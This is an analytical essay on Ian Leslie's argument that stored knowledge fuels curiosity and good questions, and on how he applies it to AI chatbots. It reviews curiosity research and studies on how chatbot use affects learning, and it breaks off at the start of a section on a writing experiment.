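# Ian Leslie on curiosity, stored knowledge and the easy answers of AI

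## What Curious argued in 2014

Ian Leslie is a British writer on psychology, culture and business. He began as a creative strategist at advertising agencies in London and New York, and later wrote for the Economist, the Guardian and the New Statesman. His second book, *Curious: The Desire to Know and Why Your Future Depends on It*, came out in Britain in April 2014 and in the United States that August. In it he argues that people become deeply curious about a subject only when they already know something about it. He also argues that search engines can weaken the habit of inquiry by answering questions instantly. The two claims don't depend on each other. Since 2023 Leslie has used his newsletter, The Ruffian, to apply the first claim to chatbots built on large language models.

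### Two kinds of curiosity

Leslie distinguishes three kinds of curiosity. Diversive curiosity is an appetite for novelty that is quickly roused and quickly satisfied. He calls it "impulsive and irresistible" (quoted in Hennie Weiss's 2014 review for Metapsychology). It leads a child to reach for an electrical socket and an adult to keep clicking from link to link. Epistemic curiosity, or deep curiosity, is the wish to understand a subject, and it takes "sustained cognitive effort". The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had used both terms in 1954. The third kind, empathic curiosity, concerns what other people think and feel, and matters less to Leslie's case about knowledge.

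Leslie sees a use for diversive curiosity. In *Episode 171* of the unSILOed podcast, he describes it as an involuntary pull that "gets you off the beaten path", and without it a person would seldom come across a new subject. It becomes a problem when the person moves on at once. The Maclean's review of the book, *The internet is promoting the wrong kind of curiosity, Ian Leslie writes*, uses a space probe to illustrate the move from diversive curiosity to sustained study. The wish to see new things makes people think of landing a probe on Mars, but getting it there requires long, disciplined study of the difficulties.

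### Why knowing something makes people want to know more

Leslie relies on the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein for the link between knowledge and curiosity. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Someone who knows nothing about a subject isn't curious about it because they don't know what they are missing, and someone who has mastered it has no gap left to notice. In between, a little learning expands a person's sense of what there is to know faster than it expands their knowledge, so the gap widens before it closes.

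Leslie borrows Loewenstein's example of the American state capitals. Someone who knows three of the fifty thinks "I know three capitals", while someone who knows 47 thinks of the three they don't know and is more likely to learn them.

Leslie put it more simply in a talk at the Royal Society of Arts in London, which The Marginalian's *A Stop-Motion Love Letter to the Power of Curiosity* (2015) transcribes in part: "The more you know, the more you want to know." Taken literally, this conflicts with Loewenstein's theory, in which curiosity rises and then falls. The two are compatible only if one distinguishes a question from a subject. The list of state capitals ends at fifty, but American history has no such end, and each answer can open further questions. Leslie's argument depends on the claim about subjects, while the experiments mostly concern single questions.

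Loewenstein was one of the researchers behind a direct test in 2009. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 students at the California Institute of Technology while showing them 40 trivia questions. For each question, the students silently guessed the answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100 per cent, and then saw the answer.

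Curiosity was highest when confidence stood near 50 per cent, and it fell away on both sides. If P is the confidence, the theory predicts that curiosity should rise with P(1 − P), a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is sure of being right or sure of being wrong, and largest at one half. The correlation was 0.44. The researchers fitted this curve to the ratings:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

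Curiosity is measured in standard deviations from each student's own average. On this curve, it is about 0.5 below average when students have no confidence in their guess, about 0.5 above at 46 per cent confidence, and almost 0.9 below when they are certain.

Two further experiments tested whether the curiosity ratings predicted memory and willingness to spend tokens or time. Sixteen students did the same task, and twelve of them came back 11 to 16 days later for a memory test. Among the answers they had first guessed wrongly, they remembered more of those they had been curious about, and the difference between high and low curiosity was large (1.11 standard deviations). In the other experiment, with thirty students, some had to spend scarce tokens to see an answer and some had to wait up to 25 seconds. The more curious they were, the more willing they were to do so, and one extra standard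 deviation of curiosity went with 3.7 more seconds of waiting.

These samples were small and the students unusually able, but researchers who screened 770 trivia questions for a later experiment found the same humped curve, using rated prior knowledge instead of confidence. Other groups have confirmed that people remember better what they were curious about. Metcalfe (2020) reviewed related work on the feeling of almost knowing, including tip-of-the-tongue states.

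However, the gap now looks like one of several motives for curiosity. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) found that curiosity about chance events depends on more than one motive. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, kept the gap as a motive but added that people seek information they will enjoy thinking about and avoid information they will not, so someone may see a gap and prefer to leave it open.

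### Which way does the cause run?

Perhaps curious people collect more knowledge. Knowledge and curiosity would then go together even if teaching facts did nothing to make anyone curious. An essay Leslie wrote for the New Statesman lends this reading some support. It cites the psychologist Sophie von Stumm for the finding that a "hungry mind" predicts achievement in education, with curiosity leading to knowledge.

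The design of the 2009 study answers part of the objection. Kang and colleagues measured each student against that student's own average, so a general difference between curious and incurious people cannot produce the curve. And if curiosity merely built up knowledge, there would be no reason to expect it to drop once a person is sure of the answer. But the students only reported how confident they were, and the researchers did not give them any knowledge. A love of astronomy, for example, may explain both why a student half-knows the astronomy answers and why that student wants to hear them.

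To settle whether knowledge causes curiosity, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group some facts about a subject and see whether its members later asked more about it than people who had learned something else. Kang and colleagues suggest only that a little knowledge might make people want more. Most likely, knowledge and curiosity each increase the other. That would be enough for Leslie's argument, provided the effect of knowledge on curiosity is real, but the trivia experiments don't measure how strong that effect is across a whole subject or over years of schooling.

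### Facts, thinking and the quarrel with Ken Robinson

Leslie has another reason for wanting facts in the head, and it does not depend on Loewenstein. He thinks that stored knowledge, meaning information a person has understood and can recall without looking it up, makes the mind work better. Salon's *Google makes us all dumber*, an extract that Leslie published in October 2014, contains a small demonstration. He asks the reader to memorise fourteen digits in five seconds, which is close to impossible, and then the letters of "lucy in the sky with diamonds", which takes about a second. The reader already has the words, the grammar and the Beatles. (Leslie counts fourteen letters too. There are 24, which helps his case.)

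The book's other main piece of evidence is a 1946 chess experiment, which Rentoul (2014) describes in *Curious By Ian Leslie*. People looked at a board set up as if in mid-game, then tried to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and experienced players did far better than novices because they already had thousands of positions in memory and could see most of the board at a glance. Skill at chess depends heavily on knowledge, even though the game looks like pure reasoning.

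Leslie also argues that asking good questions takes knowledge. Someone who has just had to look up who Richard Nixon was, he writes, is unlikely to ask a penetrating question about the Nixon presidency, and leaving our memories to the web is "a short-cut to stupidity". The Nixon example is persuasive, but it is only an example. The digits and the chessboard concern how well people take in and recall new material, not whether people who know more ask better questions. That is the part of the argument that matters most once machines supply the answers.

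This view of knowledge put Leslie at odds with Ken Robinson, the educationalist who claimed in a hugely popular TED talk that schools kill creativity. RSA's *Do schools really "kill creativity"?* (2018) quotes Robinson's view that "we get educated out of it", which is the reverse of what Leslie thinks. Weiss lists three mistaken beliefs about schooling that Leslie attacks in the book: that children can learn without a teacher's instruction, that too many facts harm creativity, and that schools should teach thinking skills instead of knowledge. Kirkus Reviews' *Curious* quotes his response to the last of these, that "the very foundation for such skills is memorized knowledge".

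Leslie grants that children start out curious. In the Salon extract, he reports that the psychologist Michelle Chouinard recorded four children talking with their caregivers and counted more than a hundred questions an hour. Paul Harris of Harvard extrapolated from her data to 40,000 explanatory questions between the ages of three and five, a large estimate to base on four children. But Leslie thinks this early curiosity fades unless adults encourage and direct it. He blames Rousseau's *Émile*, whose hero learns best when left alone, for the belief that curiosity develops without help. "All the scientific evidence suggests the opposite," he writes in the New Statesman, though he cites none for this claim.

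At least as the RSA page quotes it, Robinson's position is less extreme than the one Leslie attacks. Robinson wanted schools to give creativity the same status as literacy, and a person can want that and still think facts are indispensable. The two disagree mainly about order, since Leslie holds that knowledge has to come first, even when acquiring it is dull.

### Search engines and the missing gap

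Leslie's second claim is that we should keep some of the gap between having a question and getting an answer. "That gap is where our curiosity lives," he writes in the Salon extract. He calls the time and effort that fill it friction, a word he takes from Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, who wanted to eliminate "every possible friction point" between users and the information they wanted.

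He thinks speed does harm in two ways. The first is that an instant answer ends the wondering before it has led anywhere. In the book he describes digital technologies as "severing the final link between effort and mental exploration". When Deborah Kalb asked him in January 2016 how this happens, he described typing a few words into a search box: "your curiosity is quenched before you even had time to feel its itch." The second harm is to memory. Leslie cites the psychologist Robert Bjork, who uses the phrase "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that improve learning. Bjork recommends, for instance, leaving longer intervals between lessons so that students have to work harder to recall the last one.

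The evidence for this claim is thinner than for the first. Bjork's advice is about teaching and may not apply to search. Psychologists' experiments on search engines and memory are more directly relevant to whether it does. Leslie supports his claim that our ability to ask questions is "atrophying" with Singhal's remark that questions get lazier as the machine gets more accurate. But people may type lazier queries simply because they have learned that two words are enough.

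Loewenstein's theory does not settle the matter either, because a quick answer closes one gap in knowledge, but the first few facts about an unfamiliar subject can open several more. Mario Livio, an astrophysicist who has also written about curiosity, rejects the worry in Knowledge@Wharton's *The Power of Curiosity*. He points out that scientific researchers ask questions nobody has answered yet, so they cannot find the answers on the internet.

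Leslie would agree about the researchers, because he distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. The distinction comes from Gregory Treverton, an American intelligence analyst. In the passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Treverton says a puzzle has an answer, even if nobody has found it yet, while a mystery has no definitive answer because it depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. Leslie uses "mystery" more loosely, for any subject in which there is always more to find. Mind Tools' *Curious* summarises his version as the difference between asking "what" and asking "why". It gives his example of Jonathan Powell, a negotiator in Northern Ireland, who made progress only after asking each side why it felt so strongly.

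Search engines are very good at solving puzzles. According to Inside Higher Ed, Leslie fears that people who get used to easy puzzles will lose their taste for mysteries. Liberty Fund's *The Ends of Curiosity*, a commentary on his conversation with the podcast host Russ Roberts, makes the good point that puzzles and mysteries shouldn't be separated too sharply, because much of what researchers do is turn big mysteries into small, solvable puzzles. If so, a tool that solves puzzles quickly might also help someone working on a mystery.

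### The curiosity divide

Leslie predicts that the web will widen the difference between curious and incurious people, which he calls a "curiosity divide" on his website. People with the habit of inquiry will use the web to learn more and more, while others will settle for quick answers and videos of kittens. He told Kalb that the web is "a wonderful tool for the curious" and can launch them on "amazing journeys of discovery". It also suits people who are incurious or just lazy, and he says he is sometimes lazy himself. He advises treating Wikipedia as a starting point.

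He expects the second group to do worse in the labour market as computers take over routine intellectual work. The New Statesman essay supports this with figures showing that British workers with degrees earn 27 per cent more than those with only A-levels, and that going without a degree costs £210,000 over a lifetime. These figures measure the financial value of a degree and provide little evidence about curiosity. Leslie does not measure the divide itself over time.

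The concession is also hard to reconcile with his stronger claims. In the same Salon extract, he writes that our ability to ask questions is atrophying and that the internet is not making us stupid or incurious. The second claim is more defensible but harder to test, because if the web helps some people and harms others, a study could find no average effect even while the divide grew.

### Reception

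Moises Velasquez-Manoff, in Scientific American's *Book Review* column, called Leslie "a refreshingly commonsensical voice" in the argument over how to educate people. He thought the book reached its real point halfway through, with its defence of memorisation, though he conceded that this might seem tangential to curiosity. Publishers Weekly's review of *Curious* (2014) called the book "curiously uninspiring", superficial in its use of science and history, and as bland as the corporate world it seemed to be aimed at. These complaints were mostly about the writing. The reviewer did not challenge Leslie's claim about knowledge, but called the decline in curiosity that he laments "supposed".

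## How Leslie applies the argument to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Leslie was writing and talking about it. At first he focused more on people than on the machine. In EconTalk's *Ian Leslie on Being Human in the Age of AI* (2023), a January interview with Russ Roberts, he said that ChatGPT seems lifelike because people have become formulaic, citing music and films as evidence.

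Leslie applied the argument of *Curious* to chatbots in a newsletter essay, *Answer Machines*. The essay probably dates from late January 2023, because on 25 February he wrote that he had last discussed AI a month earlier.

### The argument of "Answer Machines"

Leslie begins with a parody of the opinion he is attacking. Schools belong to the industrial age, it goes, and AI has lowered the returns to factual knowledge, so nobody should have to memorise facts about ancient Rome or mitochondria. Schools should teach problem-solving, creativity, empathy and leadership instead. He concedes that this is not wholly wrong. Nobody can predict which skills people will need, and learning to code already looked less urgent to him than it had a year before. But he denies that teaching content has therefore become pointless. Set out in steps, his reasoning is:

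1. What a chatbot produces depends on the quality of what a person asks it.
2. To ask good questions about a subject consistently, a person has to know something about it.
3. Nobody can learn to ask good questions in the abstract, apart from any subject.
4. As answers get cheaper, good questions become more valuable.
5. So cheap answers make it more worthwhile to learn facts, not less.

Leslie (2023) recommended the essay to readers that May in *A Ruffian Catch-Up*, saying it was about why AI will increase the value of good questions. In his argument, facts are a means of asking such questions, and he says explicitly that they are not ends in themselves.

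"It's all about the prompt," Leslie writes, based on early experiments with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. That was a fair description of the tools of early 2023, but it is the step in his argument that technical progress is most likely to weaken, because a better model can do more with a vague request.

Leslie claims that people need knowledge to ask good questions consistently. He allows that someone can ask one out of pure ignorance, like the boy in the story of the emperor's new clothes, but only by luck. He defines knowledge as "information about a topic, authentically understood", so a pupil who can recite a date without knowing why it matters doesn't have it.

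Leslie thinks that questioning can't be taught in the abstract and that people learn it only by immersing themselves in a topic. Without this claim, his opponents could easily reply that schools should train children to ask questions and leave the facts to the machine. He offers it as an opinion, next to a guess that the most inspiring teachers are the ones who help students ask better questions, and he cites no research. In the same essay, he says philosophy should matter more in the age of AI because it is essentially the study of questions, which suggests that part of the skill does carry over from one subject to another. It is easier to believe that only some of the skill depends on knowing the topic. Philosophy may teach a person to spot a vague term or a hidden assumption anywhere, but it won't teach them what historians of the Civil War disagree about.

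Leslie bases his claim that questions are becoming more valuable on a prediction that Kevin Kelly of the magazine Wired made in 2004. Kelly wrote that answers would one day become so cheap that "a really good question will be worth a thousand correct answers", and he meant this literally, as a statement about market prices. When one of two things that people use together becomes cheap, demand for the other rises, and so does its price if it stays scarce. Whether good questions will stay scarce depends partly on whether machines learn to ask them. And a market price would mostly reward knowledge of the field a person works in. A vaccine researcher gains from understanding mRNA, but Kelly's prediction doesn't obviously give that researcher a reason to learn about Rome.

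### The reply to Rousseau

Leslie again blames Rousseau, who wanted children's early studies to include only what instinct drives them to learn, from experience and without verbal lessons. He says futurists who repeat this on LinkedIn are unknowingly relying on a three-hundred-year-old French philosopher. He replies, as he did in *Curious*, that curiosity grows out of knowledge. He writes that a spark of curiosity is useless without kindling, and that facts are the logs on the fire.

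This answers the charge that facts smother curiosity, but it refutes less of Rousseau's argument than Leslie suggests. In the passage Leslie quotes, Rousseau complains about making children learn symbols that mean nothing to them, and Leslie's own definition of knowledge also rules that out. Their real disagreement is about who should choose what a child learns, and whether the child's interest has to come before the lesson or can follow from it.

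If anything, Leslie has become firmer on that point. In February 2026 he interviewed Carl Hendrick, an education researcher and former English teacher. His introduction to the conversation, in *Why Do We Keep Getting Education All Wrong?*, lists "why intrinsic curiosity is overrated" among the topics. This fits his theory, though it sounds like a reversal from someone who wrote a book in praise of curiosity. If curiosity follows knowledge, a teacher who waits for pupils to become curious has the order wrong.

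### A beginner and an informed person ask about the Civil War

Leslie says a question about the roots of the American Civil War won't be very interesting until the person asking it knows something about the subject. He doesn't develop the example.

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot what caused the American Civil War. The chatbot will give a sound summary that covers slavery, the quarrel over its spread into the western territories, Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860, secession and the attack on Fort Sumter. Everyone who asks will get roughly the same list, and the beginner has no particular reason to dwell on one item rather than another.

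Now suppose the person already knows that Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone in the states that had it, and that seven states left the Union anyway before he took office. Those facts seem to conflict, so the person would naturally ask why the seven states disbelieved him, or what they feared if they did believe him. Someone who also knows that Virginia's convention voted against secession in early April 1861, and for it about two weeks later, can ask what happened in between. The chatbot will answer that Fort Sumter had fallen and Lincoln had called for troops. That raises the harder question of whether Virginians went to war over slavery or over the order to fight other Southerners, and how far anyone can separate the two.

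The informed person asks a better question because each fact they know makes another look odd. In Loewenstein's terms, they can see the gap in their knowledge. The example supports Leslie's claim that good questions need knowledge, but it doesn't show that people must have that knowledge before turning to the chatbot. Lincoln's promise and the dates of secession might well appear in the chatbot's first reply, and a beginner who read it attentively could then ask the better question.

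Leslie could answer that attentive reading is easier for people who know things. A beginner has to pick two facts out of several hundred words and notice that they don't fit, much as the novices in the chess experiment had to make sense of a board full of pieces. That answer seems right to me, but incomplete.

Still, Leslie doesn't say how much a person has to know in advance, and the case for years of history lessons rather than ten minutes' reading depends on that.

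### Facts as material for new ideas

Leslie's account of creativity gives a reason to learn about many subjects, which Kelly's prediction does not. Leslie writes that creativity starts with combining existing knowledge. He borrows an example from David Hume, in which the ideas of gold and a mountain are not very interesting separately, but a gold mountain is something new. Artists and inventors build up large stores of knowledge and draw on them without thinking, and some of their best ideas come from other fields. On this view, knowing about ancient Rome may help the vaccine researcher after all, though nobody can say in advance how. Leslie's account also explains why people should keep this knowledge in memory, since they can't look up a connection that hasn't occurred to them.

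Two months later, in *What machines don't know*, Leslie (2023) made a case for the humanities in particular. He admitted that he had long sided with C. P. Snow, the novelist and scientist who complained in 1959 that British intellectuals knew Shakespeare but were ignorant of physics. He was now drawn to Iris Murdoch's reply that literature matters most because it teaches people to picture and understand human situations, and he thought AI had made Murdoch more right than when she wrote it.

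By October 2025 he had another reason for reading widely. When developers train a model on text that other models produced, its output tends to become generic and repetitive, which engineers call model collapse. In *5 AI Failure Modes Shared By Humans*, Leslie (2025) discusses a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that people collapse too, as they return to the same friends and thoughts. While everyone else consumes social media slop, he argues, there are "increasing returns to reading great books" and to finding sources that most people ignore. His 2023 argument was that knowing things gives people an advantage, but this one depends on knowing things that other people don't, so it suits an ambitious writer better than a national curriculum.

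In the same post, Leslie warns about memorisation. An overfitted model has learned its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. Leslie compares it to a cook who has memorised every step of a recipe book but cooks anything else badly. *Curious* defended memorised knowledge as the foundation of thinking skills. The two positions are compatible if learners understand what they have memorised.

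The gold mountain example has a harder problem. A large language model has absorbed far more text than anyone could read, so if creativity were only recombining what one knows, the model should be more creative than any person. Leslie replies in "Answer Machines" that AIs don't understand anything.

### Leslie changes his mind about autocomplete

Leslie called chatbots "elaborate auto-complete machines", parasitical on existing human knowledge, and said they don't ask us questions because they only have answers. A month later he was no longer comfortable with this view. Leslie (2023) explained in *The Real Black Mirror* that he had been leaning towards the position of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argues that these systems match patterns and guess what comes next, with no concept of truth or falsity. He admitted that he had found this comforting, since a mindless copyist wasn't going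 to take over the world. But AI researchers had been getting surprising results, which suggested to him that this account was incomplete.

Leslie's new comparison was with John Dee, the Elizabethan mathematician and magician who used a polished obsidian mirror to summon spirits. In Dee's world, spirits could bring great insight, but they had wills of their own and were dangerous to deal with. Such spirits are very different from autocomplete, but Leslie offered the comparison as an analogy, not a theory of how the software works.

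In June 2023 Leslie interviewed David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. In *Are machines becoming more intelligent than us*, Leslie (2023) describes himself as agnostic overall about the threat from AI and increasingly sceptical of the loose way people in technology use the word "intelligence". Krakauer told him that language models were "Wikipedia plus", giant libraries that contain all knowledge but aren't smart, because intelligence means "doing the most with the least".

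Leslie liked that idea, but it is awkward for him, because stored knowledge looks less important if being smart means reaching the right answer without knowing much. Krakauer's own example removes some of the difficulty. Newton's laws fit on one page and replace a thousand years of recorded planetary positions, but a person has to understand them to use them. The knowledge Leslie values is more like those laws than a list of recorded positions.

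Leslie also introduces an argument by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose books influenced *Curious*. *Alison Gopnik On Whether the AIs Can Think For Themselves* presents her view that AI is a "cultural technology", comparable to the library or the printing press, and not an agent.

All five steps in Leslie's argument could hold even if chatbots were intelligent. A person could ask a poor question of a machine that understood everything and still get a dull answer. But his change of mind weakens the contrast he draws between people, who ask questions, and machines, which only answer them, and therefore weakens his defence of human creativity.

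### Do chatbots weaken curiosity?

Leslie says very little about how his argument applies to chatbots. In "Answer Machines", subtitled "Why AI Should Make Us Ask Better Questions", he argues that knowledge improves questions. He doesn't argue there that a chatbot's instant answers quench curiosity, or that people need friction between a question and its answer. He made that claim about search engines in *Curious*, and readers who want to apply it to chatbots have to do so themselves.

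The closest passage in Leslie's later writing also concerns search. In *Seduced By The Machine*, Leslie (2023) borrows the advertising writer Rory Sutherland's point that online search is designed as if people already know what they want. A property site hides a house just outside the chosen area that the buyer might have preferred, and a dating app hides a person who is an inch under the user's minimum height. Offline, people find out what they want through a messy search, which an efficient filter cuts short.

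This complaint differs from the one in *Curious*. The filter applies the first request too literally, which has little to do with speed. The complaint may not apply to chatbots at all, since asking, reading the reply and then asking for something else is closer to the messy offline search than to ticking boxes on a form.

### How Leslie uses chatbots

When he wrote "Answer Machines", Leslie found ChatGPT useful "simply as an idea". He imagined it as a competitor who read each piece and asked if he was sure it couldn't have written that. Two years later, in January 2025, he was using chatbots constantly. In a post called *How I Use ChatGPT*, he listed 44 things he had asked chatbots, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to help with over the previous few months. Friends had asked him whether these tools were just a posh Google or Wikipedia. He didn't think so, and told his readers, "You're probably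 not using it enough."

About half of Leslie's requests to chatbots are practical. He asks when to add Jerusalem artichokes to an oxtail stew, how to get from Perthshire to London by midday, and what to do about a client who is three months late in paying. These are puzzles in the sense he uses in *Curious*, and letting a machine solve them does no harm to anyone's intellectual life.

In roughly a third of the requests, Leslie asks for an explanation, and these allow his practice to be compared with his theory. One fits the theory closely. He hears what sound like "blue" notes from jazz in Herbert Howells's setting of Psalm 42, and asks whether he is imagining them, since Howells is so Anglican and English. Only someone who knows a little about both traditions could ask that, and the question has the same form as the one about Virginia.

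But he also asks beginner's questions. Standing in front of the Parthenon, he asks what it was used for, and he wants a couple of sentences on how a tornado forms. He reports that most of the requests on the list led to helpful or illuminating answers or discussions. He stresses that most were only the start of a dialogue, which weakens the claim that everything depends on the prompt, because a poor opening question does little harm if the next one can be better. Knowledge is still necessary, since a person has to learn enough from the first answer to think of the second question.

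Some of Leslie's requests are harder to reconcile with his theory. He asks for a summary of a five-thousand-word essay, together with the counter-arguments. He also asks who a character in *A Suitable Boy* is, having met him earlier in the novel and forgotten. *Curious* recommends desirable difficulties, which might include leafing back to find out. Leslie's use of summaries for the *Iliad* is easier to defend. He asks for the plot of each book as he starts it, so the summary gives him some knowledge to read with and doesn't replace the reading.

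### The rule against AI drafts

A year later, Leslie (2026) set a limit in *How Not To Use AI*, telling readers not to let a chatbot write for them. He argues that people dislike signs of artificiality in human communication, and that the stock phrases of AI prose have already become clichés that mark the absence of the writer's mind. His more interesting reason for not generating drafts is that "the drafting of a thought is the thinking of it", a fact he says he resents. He also doesn't believe that a writer can fix the problem by editing, because once a machine's draft is in front of him, it blots out his own words.

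Here Leslie does apply something like the friction claim to chatbots. He argues that the effort of drafting is part of how a writer forms a thought, so a tool that removes the effort also removes some of the thinking. His evidence is his own experience of writing, and he is discussing composition rather than curiosity.

If drafting is thinking, as the rule assumes, then working out the counter-arguments to an essay is surely thinking too, yet that is one of the jobs on the earlier list that Leslie gave to a chatbot. The most likely defence is that nobody can read everything closely, while writers have to answer for what appears under their name. That is sensible for a professional who already knows a great deal, but a student who reads the summary instead of the essay may never gain the knowledge that Leslie says good questions require.

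The limit may also be hard to keep to. In February 2026, *Pitfalls of AI journalism* (Leslie, 2026) discussed a chart of one sports reporter's articles over six years, made by Pangram Labs, whose software tries to detect AI-generated text. Leslie says the analysis may be wrong, but if it is correct, the reporter began the year using AI to finish pieces and went from having it tidy drafts to having it produce them. Leslie's own requests to AI include checking a piece for flow and finding ways to make it 30 per cent shorter, which is quite close to the reporter's earlier use.

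Leslie's habits are reasonably consistent with his theory, but they are weak evidence for it, because he came to chatbots after a career of reading and writing. That background puts him on the fortunate side of the curiosity divide he predicted in 2014.

### Einstein's falling man

By August 2026 Leslie had a new account of what machines lack. In *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, Leslie (2026) observes that sceptics used to say AI can't reason. Now that it solves problems that had stumped the best mathematicians for decades, he says, they claim they meant something else by reasoning. He thinks "LLMs can't jump", a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, identifies a better boundary between what AI can and can't do.

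Zahavy's main example is from 1907, when Albert Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof. The man would feel weightless, and an apple he let go of would float beside him, just as if he were drifting in deep space. This eventually led Einstein to the idea that mass changes the shape of space and time, and that objects move along the paths this shape creates. Almost the only data pointing that way was a small unexplained wobble in Mercury's orbit, which most scientists attributed to an unseen planet. Einstein had a bodily sense of what weight is like, and he was convinced that the universe could not run on one set of rules for gravity and another for electromagnetism. Zahavy argues that a language model could have helped with the mathematics afterwards, but could not have come up with the idea.

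Leslie adds the example of Churchill. C. P. Snow thought Churchill's judgement was seriously defective, but Churchill saw that Hitler was an absolute danger when sensible people around him did not. Leslie suspects that humans are more likely to keep their edge over machines in insight than in judgement, the advantage people often cite.

This differs from the gold mountain example. In 2023 Leslie said that creativity starts with combining what one knows, but now he says the creative step goes beyond the available data. Knowledge still matters, because only someone who understood both Newton and Maxwell could have been bothered that their theories worked so differently. But plenty of physicists understood both, so stored knowledge doesn't explain why it was Einstein who made the leap.

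Leslie complains that AI enthusiasts answer every criticism with "not yet", an answer nobody can refute. He has a point, but his own claim about insight is also hard to refute, since he doesn't say what a machine would have to discover to prove him wrong.

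## Do easy answers weaken learning and curiosity?

Leslie claims that the effort of finding an answer helps a person learn, and that the wait sustains curiosity. Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have run many experiments on learning with chatbots but very few on curiosity.

### Memory before chatbots

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments in their 2011 paper *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. Psychologists call this kind of reliance on a tool cognitive offloading, which means letting the tool do some of the remembering or thinking that one would otherwise do oneself.

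In another of the four experiments, people tried to answer hard questions and then named the colours of words. Words to do with computers slowed them down, and the researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet. A team that repeated 21 social science experiments from Nature and Science reported in 2018 that it could not reproduce this result. The team did not repeat the typing experiment, so that finding still stands, but it does little to support Leslie's argument because everyone saw the statements equally quickly and differed only in whether they expected to have access to them later.

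Leslie also relied on Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties, whose benefits don't always last. *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, 2026) tested one of them in Nigerian primary schools by mixing different types of maths problem within a practice session. Scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations on short-term tests, mostly among weaker pupils, but not on the cumulative end-of-year tests. Many chatbot experiments test people within the hour, so their results could fade in the same way.

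### Practising with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, whose prompts the researchers had written to protect learning, and some with neither. During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. After the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than pupils who had practised without a chatbot.

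GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice grades with it showed no sign of learning anything extra. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) note in *AI Meets the Classroom* that GPT Tutor made fewer errors than GPT Base and also did not give solutions directly. The experiment can't show which of these safeguards reduced the harm.

Within a quarter of an hour, people who have had AI help can start to do worse alone than people who have not. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already given each solution, so they only had to type "answer?" to get it. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The chatbot group solved 57 per cent of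 them and the control group 73 per cent.

But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the practice problems right, and someone bad at fractions could pass that filter by copying from the chatbot. In a second experiment they tested everybody beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, or 0.19 standard deviations among 585 people. In a third experiment, 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, and the gap was 76 per cent against 89.

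The control groups had spent the session practising, and in the fractions experiments they saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. So the chatbot's users may simply have had less practice, without any damage to their abilities.

Experienced people can also learn less when they use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could produce the full code. That half scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the programs significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without an assistant had run into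 more errors and had to fix them. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so commercial interest is an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Summaries and essays

Leslie complained in 2014 that Google had removed friction, but ten years later researchers were using it as the more effortful alternative to chatbots. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Shiri Melumad describes seven experiments that she and Jin Ho Yun ran with more than 10,000 participants. Most participants learned about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either a Google search or a chatbot, then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice, which readers found less helpful even though they didn't know where it came from.

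Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT, to rule out that web searchers just come across a wider range of facts. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes this design and points out a weakness of the experiments, which is that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Short, dull advice may therefore mean that the writer knew little, or only that the writer didn't try very hard. Still, the chatbot users felt they had learned less.

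*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted far more attention in 2025 but is weaker evidence. They asked 54 students to write essays, 18 with a chatbot, 18 with Google and 18 with neither, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the chatbot group. According to *Coach not crutch*, by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), these students were also less likely to recall a sentence from their essays straight afterwards, but nobody tested how well they wrote without the chatbot. The poorer recall is unsurprising, because people struggle to quote sentences they didn't compose. The results fit Leslie's reason for refusing AI drafts, that drafting is thinking, but with such small groups and no test of skill, the experiment can't show that chatbots make anyone a worse writer.

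### When less effort teaches more

Lira and colleagues did run that test, and their results are the hardest for Leslie to explain. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, another practised alone, and a third didn't practise at all. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without help.

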